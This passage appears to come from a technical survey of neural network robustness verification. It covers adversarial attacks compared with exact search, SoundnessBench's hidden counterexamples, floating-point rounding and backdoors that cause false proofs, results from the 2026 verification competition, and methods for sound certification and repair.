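| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Linear bound | 2/255 | 39.14 | 48.23 | 49.84 | 50.20 | 53.59 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Linear bound | 8/255 | 72.93 | 76.52 | 77.29 | 77.60 | 78.52 |

Exact search found a counterexample for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for others that PGD missed. It settled every test image in five of the eleven rows, so the number of images PGD missed is exact for those rows.

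The gaps are proportionally larger when misclassified images are excluded, since those need no attack. For the small convolutional network at ε = 0.1, 249 of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified but had a counterexample within that distance. PGD found no counterexample for 27 of them, or 11%. At ε = 0.4 there were 2,285 such images, and PGD missed 976, or 43%.

Most misses occurred where the nearest counterexample was almost as far from the centre as the region allowed. For four of the small convolutional networks, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the images by this distance. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached ε. Failing inputs usually fill more of the region when the nearest one is close to the centre, so more starting points lead to one. When the nearest one is close to the edge, there may be only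 a small pocket of them, like the one near x = 1 in the example above.

This analysis used a single random start per image, so restarts would have recovered some of the misses, though they don't recover all of them. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight that a small convolutional network still classified correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search found a change of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

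### How close attacks come to the nearest counterexample

Another way to test an attack is to compare the counterexample it finds with the nearest one that exists. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this with Reluplex in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They started with a counterexample from the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient method that tries to minimize the change to the input. They then used Reluplex to check whether a closer one existed, and used binary search to find the distance to the nearest counterexample to within 0.001.

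The network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For each of ten MNIST digits, the attack tried to produce each of the nine wrong labels, which gave 90 problems. Reluplex finished 38 of them, and the true nearest counterexamples were on average 11.6% closer to the original image than the attack's. In many cases the difference was 30% or 40%. If a developer chose an ε between the two distances, the region would contain a counterexample, but not the one the attack found.

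The large errors came from local minima, because the gradient at first led away from the nearest counterexample. A small initial step towards that counterexample was enough for gradient descent to reach it, but random initial steps did not help much. So the attack needed a first step in the right direction, which Carlini and colleagues knew only because Reluplex had already found the counterexample.

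They also used the exact distances to test a defence. On the 35 problems that Reluplex finished for both the original and the retrained network, training on PGD examples increased the average distance to the nearest counterexample from 0.039 to 0.165. Measured by the attack alone, the average rose from 0.042 to 0.18, almost the same ratio. The attack overestimated the distances but gave a good estimate of how much the training helped. The exact results also showed that training had made 7 of the 35 cases worse, by 12.8% on average.

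A heuristic can sometimes match exact search if it uses the network's linear pieces. The attack in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) repeatedly picks a random point near the best counterexamples found so far, identifies the linear piece that contains it, and solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest failing input in that piece. It checked at most 1,531 pieces per image. On two small MNIST networks, it found the same minimum distance as a mixed-integer solver for all 50 images tested, in two seconds or less on average.

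The Carlini–Wagner distances for the same images were 3% and 7% too large on average, and up to 45% too large. But the new attack could not show that its answers were the best possible. Croce and Hein could tell whether they were only because the exact solver had solved the same 50 cases.

### Attacks built from verification methods

The relaxations that verifiers use for proofs can also guide a search for counterexamples. Awasthi and colleagues built an attack from a semidefinite relaxation whose solution assigns a vector to each input pixel. The attack projects these vectors onto a random direction to get a number for each pixel, repeats this for many directions, and keeps the best result.

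The new attack was tested at ε = 0.3 on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, trained on PGD examples. It succeeded on 244 of 800 images where PGD had failed, and on 297 of 300 where PGD had succeeded. Each relaxation took about 200 seconds to solve. The attack was compared only with PGD, and stronger attacks have appeared since.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) set a harder test in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. They first attacked the images with AutoAttack and two improved versions of PGD, running each PGD version with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that need no manual tuning with two other attacks, FAB and Square (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues then ran the α,β-CROWN verifier on the images for which every attack had failed, and kept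 only the "hard instances" that the verifier had not proved robust.

Their own method, BaB-Attack, searches through the on/off states of ReLUs instead of moving an input around. It starts with a pool of near misses, which are inputs from PGD whose margins are positive but small. Two searches then run in parallel:

- One search starts with the whole region and fixes the states of several ReLUs at a time. It discards cases with a positive lower bound and favours those with the most negative ones. A mixed-integer solver then examines the most promising cases, usually with some further ReLUs fixed to the states that most near misses share.
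- The other search starts from a near miss and keeps most of its ReLU states. It frees the ReLUs on which the near misses disagree, and a mixed-integer solver looks for the best combination.

Verifiers often work on the case with the worst bound first. This produces a wide, shallow search tree, but counterexamples usually turn up only after the search has fixed many ReLUs. BaB-Attack reaches deep cases quickly but skips many others, so a counterexample may still exist when it finds none.

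The table shows results for six adversarially trained networks, each tested on 10,000 images. The first four columns of counts cover only images that the network classified correctly. The last two show the number of hard instances for which BaB-Attack and a general mixed-integer solver each found a counterexample within one hour per image.

| Network | ε | Correct | Strong attacks succeed | Proved robust | Hard instances | BaB-Attack | Mixed-integer solver |
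|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 9,794 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 9,633 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 32 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 6,563 | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 6,873 | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 7,418 | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 6 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 6,314 | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 26 | 9 |

The strong attacks had already succeeded on 13,430 images. BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 88 more, an increase of 0.7%. Several other attacks did much worse on the hard instances. The best of them, Square with more steps than usual, found seven counterexamples.

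Searching around near misses made the biggest difference on MNIST B. Zhang and colleagues found 6 counterexamples when they searched only from the whole region, and 31 when they also searched around near misses. A gradient attack can therefore be useful even when it fails, because the inputs it produces may be close to a real counterexample.

BaB-Attack left more than 3,100 images undecided. By contrast, exact search in Tjeng and colleagues' experiment left no image undecided on four small convolutional MNIST networks trained on a linear bound. A better attack alone could not achieve this, because it cannot prove robustness.

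In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, a conference talk about BaB-Attack, Zhang says that α,β-CROWN now includes the method. Other complete verifiers use simpler searches. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) tests the relaxation's worst points, and the one in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) repeatedly runs MI-FGSM, a gradient attack with momentum.

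### Counterexamples that verifiers also miss

Zhou and colleagues created SoundnessBench to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. This required networks with known counterexamples that ordinary attacks would not find. The benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, most of which the verifiers missed.

The inputs are random points with 10 to 75 coordinates, each with a random label from two classes. For ten points per network, Zhou and colleagues planted a counterexample near a corner of the perturbation region, where every coordinate differed from the centre by at least 98% of ε, the maximum allowed change. Tjeng and colleagues had suggested that training a network to have many counterexamples near this limit could make it look robust to PGD.

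The training loss had two conflicting parts. One made the network misclassify the planted points, but stopped having an effect once the wrong class led by 0.01. The other trained the network to resist PGD everywhere else. To keep the network resistant to earlier attacks, each training step also used PGD examples from up to 300 recent rounds. In a separate test on one architecture, none of the counterexamples stayed hidden when training used only the latest round's examples.

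Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack. They kept only the planted counterexamples in regions where neither attack found a counterexample. Of the original 260, 206 remained.

Each verifier had 100 seconds per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each verifier found a counterexample. Where a cell has two numbers for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, the first is for splitting on activations and the second is for splitting on inputs. Marabou's two numbers are for its 2023 and 2024 versions.

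| Architecture | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 convolutional layer | 36 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 2.8 |
| 2 convolutional layers | 34 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 convolutional layers | 36 | 2.5 / 3.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Convolutional with average pooling | 20 | 17.5 / 0 | 7.5 / 10 | 0 | 25 / 25 |
| Convolutional with tanh | 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
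| Convolutional with sigmoid | 11 | 0 / 65 | 0 / 55 | 0 | 55 / 50 |
| Vision transformer | 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Not supported | 0 / not supported |
| Fully connected, 4 hidden layers | 18 | 5.5 / 0 | 11.1 / 11.1 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | 13 | 12.5 / 25 | 12.5 / 25 | 0 | 0 / 0 |

Even the high figures for sigmoid networks are misleading, because they average the results for two networks, one with a single hidden counterexample and one with ten. The 65% for α,β-CROWN must be the average of 100% and 30%, so it found only 4 of the 11 counterexamples.

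Some of the successes came from attacks and depended on chance. On one average-pooling network, α,β-CROWN's success rate varied between 55.6% and 66.7% over five runs with different random seeds, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the random starting points of its built-in PGD attack. In other cases, verifiers wrongly claimed to have proved robustness, which is the error the benchmark was originally designed to catch.

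The planted counterexamples are hard to find largely because they lie very close to the decision boundary. On an average-pooling network with ε = 0.5, the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026 away on average, measured as the largest change to any coordinate. On a vision transformer with ε = 0.2, it was 0.00073 away. If a pocket of misclassified inputs in the average-pooling network's 25-dimensional region extended only that far in every direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the region. Gradients could still lead an attack to it from farther away, but training on PGD examples made that less likely.

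Such a small pocket is also hard for branch and bound to find. The verifier can never discard the case that contains it, but the inputs it tests there will probably miss the pocket and have positive margins. It has to keep splitting until either the relaxation's worst point lands inside the pocket or few unstable ReLUs remain. This is certain to happen eventually because the benchmark's networks use ReLUs, but it may take longer than 100 seconds.

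SoundnessBench does not show how often ordinary training produces hidden counterexamples, because its designers planted them deliberately. Its networks are also hard to verify even on the regular problems, which have no planted counterexample. No verifier proved more than 20% of these on the networks with three convolutional layers. But the results show that a counterexample may exist even when strong attacks and a complete verifier all fail to find one.

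### Strong attacks on current networks

Exact search can't handle large image classifiers, so researchers mostly compare one attack with another. Accuracy under AutoAttack is the main measure in robustness benchmarks, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*.

Recent papers differ on how many counterexamples PGD misses that stronger attacks find. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The network classified 51.31% of the images correctly under a 50-step PGD attack but only 42.43% under AutoAttack, so PGD overestimated its robustness by nearly 9 percentage points. By contrast, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) found that ordinary PGD on ImageNet typically came within 1% of the result from a set of attacks that required much more computation.

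The difference may come from how the networks were trained. The CIFAR-10 network was trained with a fast method based on one-step attacks, which can produce networks that resist weak attacks but not strong ones. In the same experiments at that radius, a network trained with the simplest one-step method classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly, but none under AutoAttack. The ImageNet networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of models that had already been tested against strong attacks.

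Different attacks may miss the same counterexamples, so their agreement does not show that they have found nearly all of them. On smaller networks, a verifier can prove robustness for some of the images where attacks fail and leave the rest undecided. The undecided images do not usually seem to be vulnerable. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that complete verifiers often prove robustness for PGD-trained networks on inputs where incomplete verifiers fail. BaB-Attack added only a small number of counterexamples, which also suggests that most undecided images are not vulnerable, though it left most of the hard instances unresolved.

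*Stop Walking in Circles!* notes that there are no provable bounds to rely on for networks the size of ImageNet classifiers. A stronger attack can show that an earlier estimate of robustness was too high, but nobody can yet measure how many counterexamples the strongest attacks still miss on these networks.

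## Can a reported proof or counterexample be trusted on a real computer?

A developer can check a reported counterexample by running it on the deployed program. A reported proof is harder to trust because most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds its intermediate results. The verifier may also round its own results or contain bugs. On ordinarily trained networks, the known false proofs caused by rounding mostly involve regions where the minimum margin is extremely close to zero. On networks designed to mislead verifiers, a tool can report robustness even though the deployed program misclassifies almost every image.

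### How rounding can flip a margin

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, and double precision keeps 53. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store.

Just above 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, single precision can store only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again. The order of a sum can then decide its sign, as these four margins show:

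| Calculation, from left to right | Exact result | Single-precision result |
|---|---|---|
| 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −16,777,216 − 1 + 16,777,216 + 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −16,777,216 + 16,777,216 − 1 + 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the program gives a wrong answer where the real-valued network is correct, so a valid proof about the real-valued network does not hold for the program. In the third row, the real-valued network fails but the program does not, so a counterexample for the real-valued network is not a counterexample for the program.

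Networks rarely contain numbers this large. A single-precision operation normally has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and these errors accumulate over thousands of operations. They will seldom change the sign of a margin of 0.1 but can easily change that of a margin of 10⁻⁷.

The order of operations depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, it can also vary between runs. Szász and colleagues therefore treat the deployed network as having a set of possible outputs for each input.

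Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding matters both in the network's own execution and in the verifier's calculations. A verifier that uses exact fractions eliminates only the rounding errors in its own calculations.

### False proofs for ordinarily trained networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier. They darkened MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, with a minimum margin barely above zero. They then searched the verified region for an image that the deployed program misclassified.

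Jia and Rinard tested 64 images with each of five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers, making 320 cases. They found a failing image in 82 of them. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. In 18 cases, the near-worst input that the verifier supplied already failed on the program, so they needed little searching.

Darkening the images made these failures much more likely than on ordinary test images. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, left the MNIST images unchanged and adjusted the radius instead. They found an adversarial example with a gradient method, measured its distance from the original image, and ran a verifier on the region with exactly that radius, which the verifier should never have certified as safe because the region contains the adversarial example.

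| Verifier | Network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | One hidden neuron, two classes | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden neurons, ordinary training | 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden neurons, weights kept positive | 5,108 of 8,406 (60.8%) |

Jin and colleagues also found violations of randomized smoothing certificates. Their success rate reached 21.11%, although the certificates allowed a failure probability of only 0.1%.

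Some of these violations may come from the way they measured distance. For the neural networks, they calculated the distance in ordinary floating point, so the true distance may have been slightly larger than the certified radius. For linear classifiers, they also tried a stricter test that used a guaranteed upper limit on the distance. With this test, the success rate fell from about 50% to about 5% on random linear classifiers, and the highest rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16% on linear classifiers trained on MNIST.

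Murray looked for false certificates at practical radii, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It certifies an input if the input's margin is greater than L · ε, where the Lipschitz constant L limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. This limit is usually much too cautious, so the slack might be enough to absorb any rounding in the network.

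Murray found false certificates caused by rounding in three image networks, stopping after 30 for each network. Their radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates. The search could have missed some, but the result suggests that rounding is a minor risk for networks like these when nobody has tampered with the weights.

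### Networks designed to mislead a verifier

If a developer verifies a network that someone else supplied, the supplier could have chosen weights that make rounding errors large or that exploit the verifier's errors.

Loose bounds give some protection against false proofs. Jia and Rinard ran CROWN, a linear bound method, on their 32 original MNIST images and proved 29 of them robust. CROWN proved none of the darkened versions robust, so it avoided MIPVerify's mistakes. But it gave a false proof for a network they designed to cause one. To save time, verifiers often merge consecutive layers when every ReLU between them is on. The merged layer is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the deployed program computes the layers one by one and rounds differently. Jia and Rinard found failing inputs for all five ways of running the network.

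Dániel Zombori and colleagues fooled a complete verifier by adding a backdoor to a network, a hidden part that changes the network's outputs under certain conditions. Szász and colleagues explain that the attack exploited numerical errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver. They repeated the attack on several tools. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly missed the backdoor, but tools that relied only on bound propagation detected it.

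Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not prevent every attack of this kind. Murray modified the three image networks to contain very large quantities that cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors, like the sums in the table above. The MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The exact-fraction certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at the usual radius of 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those. The same change produced 204 false certificates (2.5% of certified images) on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. These are minimum counts because the search was incomplete.

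### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-valued network, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program might produce.

An interval that contains the true result of a calculation may not contain the result a program computes, even for a sum of three known numbers. Suppose a verifier calculates 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 in single precision, rounding its lower limits down and its upper limits up. Every step is exact, so it returns the interval from 1 to 1, which contains the true result. But a single-precision program that adds the 1 before subtracting can get 0, which is outside the interval.

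Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the program's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown or can vary, the verifier needs an order that gives the lowest possible result. Neither sorting the numbers by value nor sorting them by magnitude always produces such an order. They conjecture that finding one is NP-hard.

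To test existing tools, researchers added backdoors to an MNIST network that reacted to the computing environment instead of the input. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and only 0.11% in others. One version switched between these accuracies when the number of images processed together on the same GPU changed from 1 to 10.

They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, using the first 100 MNIST test images:

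| What activates the backdoor | Configurations that missed it | Activated in an environment they tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 | No |

Every verifier therefore missed at least two backdoors. DeepPoly, DeepZ and their refined versions detected the harder one, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, such as wider intervals that happened to include the bad output. The hardest backdoor is activated only by an unusual order of addition, which did not occur in any of the eight environments they tried. They argue that a verifier should still detect this backdoor, since developers can seldom list every order that a complex system might use.

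The experiment shows what an attacker can hide but doesn't measure how often ordinary networks behave this way. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem, because the verifier would describe the mathematical network more accurately but would still not accurately describe the deployed one.

### Bugs that have nothing to do with rounding

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their false proofs come from ordinary programming errors. The hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench revealed one such error in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

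The error concerned average pooling, in which a network replaces each small window of numbers with its average. Both tools calculated bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which treated the stride (how far the window moves each time) as equal to the window's width. When the two differed, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both tools reported false proofs for all nine regions when they split on activations. When they split on inputs, α,β-CROWN reported six and NeuralSAT three. Zhou and colleagues gave the test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the error.

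Two tools that share a library can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between tools that don't. SuperSimple, which was entered in the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA.

The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for all ten problems with hidden counterexamples on a tanh network, and for 19 of 20 on two vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but nobody has identified the exact cause. The same version had reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark at the 2023 competition, and the organisers later found these proofs unsound. No tool had found a counterexample in that benchmark, so comparing the tools' results could not expose the error. SoundnessBench found no false proofs from PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou.

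The 2026 competition included 60 SoundnessBench problems. One entrant, ACT, also has a built-in test for such bugs. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds ACT calculated. The test can reveal an error but cannot show that none exists.

### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that satisfied the specification to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance enlarges the region, which can introduce counterexamples that the original region did not contain.

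The small two-input network from the first section shows how two contradictory answers could both count as correct. If c = 2.00005, the minimum margin over the square is 0.00005, so the network is robust. Suppose one tool proves this, and another returns the point (1.0001, 0), which lies just outside the square and has a margin of −0.00015. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers would accept both the proof and the counterexample.

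In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy the original specification exactly. They then recomputed the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU and sorted the results as follows:

| Input | Recomputed output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the specification exactly | Satisfies it exactly | Correct counterexample, full points |
| Satisfies the specification exactly | Misses by at most 0.0001 | "Correct with tolerance", full points |
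| Satisfies the specification exactly | Misses by more than 0.0001 | Incorrect |
| Violates the specification | – | Incorrect |

The second row protects tools that find a genuine counterexample so close to the boundary that rounding in ONNX Runtime puts it on the other side. But the organisers do not use these near misses to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

Under this rule, (1.0001, 0) is incorrect because it lies outside the square. A tool that returned (1, 0) would get full points because the point's margin of 0.00005 is within the tolerance. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but the organisers no longer treat the near miss as an established violation.

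The rule makes decisions reproducible, but they still depend on the computer. ONNX Runtime also rounds, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a different implementation could classify a borderline point differently. The relevant test for a particular product is to run the input on its own software and hardware, several times if the results can vary.

### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

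Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result in the competition's regular track, which contained 3,373 problems. Incorrect results also include reported violations with no counterexample, so an incorrect result is not necessarily a false proof.

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | A late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples contributed |
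| NeuralSAT | 94 | None given |
| nnenum | 58 | None given |
| SuperSimple | 14 | None given |
| ACT | 10 | None given |
| SobolBox | 2 | Its "robust" answers rely on sampling, which is not sound |
| CORA | 1 | None given |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | None given |

A bug in Agate made its counterexamples invalid, so none of them counted as correct in the competition. Its developer has since fixed the bug. SobolBox searches for the network's extreme outputs and reports "robust" if all the outputs it finds are safe. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, because the search can miss a worse output.

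These causes are largely unrelated, and Ladner and colleagues do not say how many of the other errors came from rounding. For comparison, NeuralSAT solved 2,637 problems correctly and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164.

Bright, n2v, NNV, PyRAT and Vibecheck had no incorrect results. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Vibecheck's clean record is encouraging but does not show that all its proofs were right.

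### Rounding bounds outwards

Jia and Rinard, as well as Jin and colleagues, warn that verifying a slightly larger region or subtracting a small amount from every certified radius to allow for rounding error does not guarantee robustness, because the error depends on the network and can be much larger than the allowance. Jin and colleagues found adversarial examples for a specially constructed linear classifier even after reducing its certified radius by 0.1.

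Outward rounding replaces this guess with a calculation. The verifier represents each number as an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. If the method is sound in exact arithmetic, the lower end of the final interval is a valid bound despite the verifier's rounding. When Jin and colleagues applied outward rounding to random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell to zero, but they did not test it on neural networks. PyRAT uses outward rounding on CPUs.

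This protects the verifier's calculations, but the verifier still has to account for the deployed program. It can follow the program's exact order of operations, as Szász and colleagues suggest, or allow for every order at once. A standard limit on the error in a sum of n numbers is roughly

(n − 1) · u · (sum of the numbers' absolute values)

where u is the largest relative rounding error, 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. This limit holds for any order of addition. For 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, it is about 4, so the computed sum must lie between about −3 and 5. That range contains both of the results found earlier, 0 and 1, but it is much wider than necessary.

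Murray's method uses error limits of this general kind. It can't simply calculate a Lipschitz constant for the program, because rounding can make the output jump however close two inputs are. Instead, it keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-valued network and certifies an input only if

computed margin > L · ε + E₁ + E₂

where E₁ limits the rounding error at the original input and E₂ limits it everywhere in the region. The developer can tighten both limits by also running the network once in double precision.

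The table shows the effect on certified accuracy for single-precision networks. It also shows results for GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that accounts for floating-point rounding. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, with 62 classes in ByClass and 47 in Balanced.

| Dataset | Murray: ignoring rounding in the network | Murray: with rounding limits | Murray: with tighter limits | GPUPoly: ignoring rounding in the network | GPUPoly: with rounding limits |
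|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST ByClass | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST Balanced | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

The last column is too favourable to GPUPoly because Murray's modified version did not count all of the single-precision rounding. GPUPoly also had an easier task, since its regions lay inside Murray's. On the other hand, the networks' training encouraged small Lipschitz constants, which favours Murray's method.

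In double precision, accounting for rounding did not reduce certified accuracy for either Murray's certifier or GPUPoly. In half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, neither tool certified anything. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after an initial calculation that took up to about three minutes for each network. GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per input on a GPU.

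Murray's method rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments. On the networks with manipulated weights, it certified nothing at the usual radii. Its guarantee holds only if the computer rounds each operation to the nearest number it can represent, which excludes some specialised hardware and combined operations.

### Verifying the program or changing its arithmetic

Another approach is to analyse the floating-point program itself. Some researchers translate a network into a C program and apply a verifier that models each rounding step. Murray reports that Edoardo Manino and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, but that the available verifiers solved few of its problems. FMIPVerify, a mixed-integer method that also models floating-point execution, has been limited to small networks on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels.

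Jia and Rinard considered an exact mixed-integer solver and saw three obstacles. It would probably be too slow, every calculation that prepares the problem would also have to be exact, and the answer would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic. Standard deep learning libraries do not provide such networks.

It may be easier to change the network so that both programs can compute the same result. If all activations and weights are multiples of fixed step sizes, and the steps are large compared with the possible rounding error, the program can round each result to the correct multiple, so the order of addition no longer matters. Binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, are an extreme example, and verifiers for them can be sound and complete on a real computer. However, the developer has to train and deploy a more restricted network, and Jia and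 Rinard noted that researchers had studied robust training for such networks much less.

### Proofs that another program can check

A proof-producing verifier returns evidence for each "robust" answer. For a ReLU network, the evidence can be a tree of cases with a set of multipliers for each final case. A separate program, preferably a much simpler one, then checks the tree.

In the small network with c = 2.5, consider the case where both ReLUs are on. The margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, and x₁ is at most 1. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the quantity λ(x₁ − 1) is never positive, so

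2.5 − 2x₁ ≥ 2.5 − 2x₁ + λ(x₁ − 1)

With λ = 2, the right-hand side is exactly 0.5, which proves the case. If rounding in the verifier gives λ = 1.9999 instead, the right-hand side becomes 0.5001 − 0.0001x₁, which is still at least 0.5 because x₁ ≤ 1. A checker that uses exact fractions can confirm this without trusting the calculation that produced λ. A poor multiplier cannot make the checker accept a false claim, though it may cause the checker to reject a true one.

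Proof checking can therefore catch many rounding errors and bugs in the verifier. It would catch an error like the average-pooling bug only if the checker itself handled pooling correctly. It also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed program. To cover that, the verifier would have to prove that the margin always exceeds a guaranteed limit on the program's rounding error, not just zero.

The size of these proofs makes this approach computationally demanding. Zhou and colleagues also note that existing proof systems work only with particular verifiers and cannot check results from most others. The competition did not require proofs for "robust" answers in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. They cite a growing body of research on proof production, including 2026 work by NeuralSAT's developers.

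### Formally verified certifiers

Developers can prove once that the certifier is correct instead of checking each answer. Tobler and colleagues did this for their certifier, which computes with exact fractions. Lipschitz-based certification suits this approach because the calculation is short. But exact fractions are slow, and the one-off calculation for the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours, mostly to bound how much each layer can stretch its input. Murray reduced the time to 19.5 seconds by doing most of the calculation in double precision, with a guaranteed limit on the rounding error.

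Murray also checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. AI tools helped develop the proofs, and Murray audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements. This audit matters because Rocq can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem describes the intended network.

The Rocq proof does not cover the certifier that produced the experimental results, which is about 2,000 lines of Python. Murray found that the certifier's real-arithmetic results exactly matched those of Tobler and colleagues' verified program on three networks, and audited the floating-point parts by hand. Generating the program directly from the Rocq proof would remove this gap, but Murray leaves that to future work.

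## What does a counterexample tell the developer, and what can it miss?

A counterexample gives the developer a specific input on which the network violates its specification. The developer can use it to reproduce the error, refute a claim of robustness, correct the specification or improve the network. But a person might find the input ambiguous, or the system might never receive such an input. A proof that no counterexample exists covers only the region the verifier searched.

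### Using a failing input

With a counterexample, the developer can reproduce the error and keep the input as a test for later versions of the network. If the verifier only computes a bound that fails to prove robustness, the developer has no input to run.

A counterexample sometimes reflects an error in the specification rather than in the network. Reluplex found inputs on which 35 aircraft networks violated a property, but the networks' behaviour turned out to be acceptable.

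If the network is wrong, the developer can retrain it or repair it by changing a few weights directly. Repair is simplest when only the last layer changes. The earlier layers then produce the same outputs for a given input, so the difference between the correct class's score and any other class's score is a linear function of the last layer's weights. A linear program can therefore find the smallest weight change that corrects a given list of inputs.

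Take the small two-input network with c = 1.5, and give its two ReLUs adjustable weights:

h(x₁, x₂) = 1.5 − w₁ · ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − w₂ · ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both weights start at 1, and the verifier returns the counterexample (1, 0). To raise the margin at that point to 0.1, the weights must add up to 1.4.

| Repair | w₁ | w₂ | Margin at (1, 0) | Lowest margin in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
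| Reduce one weight | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5, at (1, 1) |
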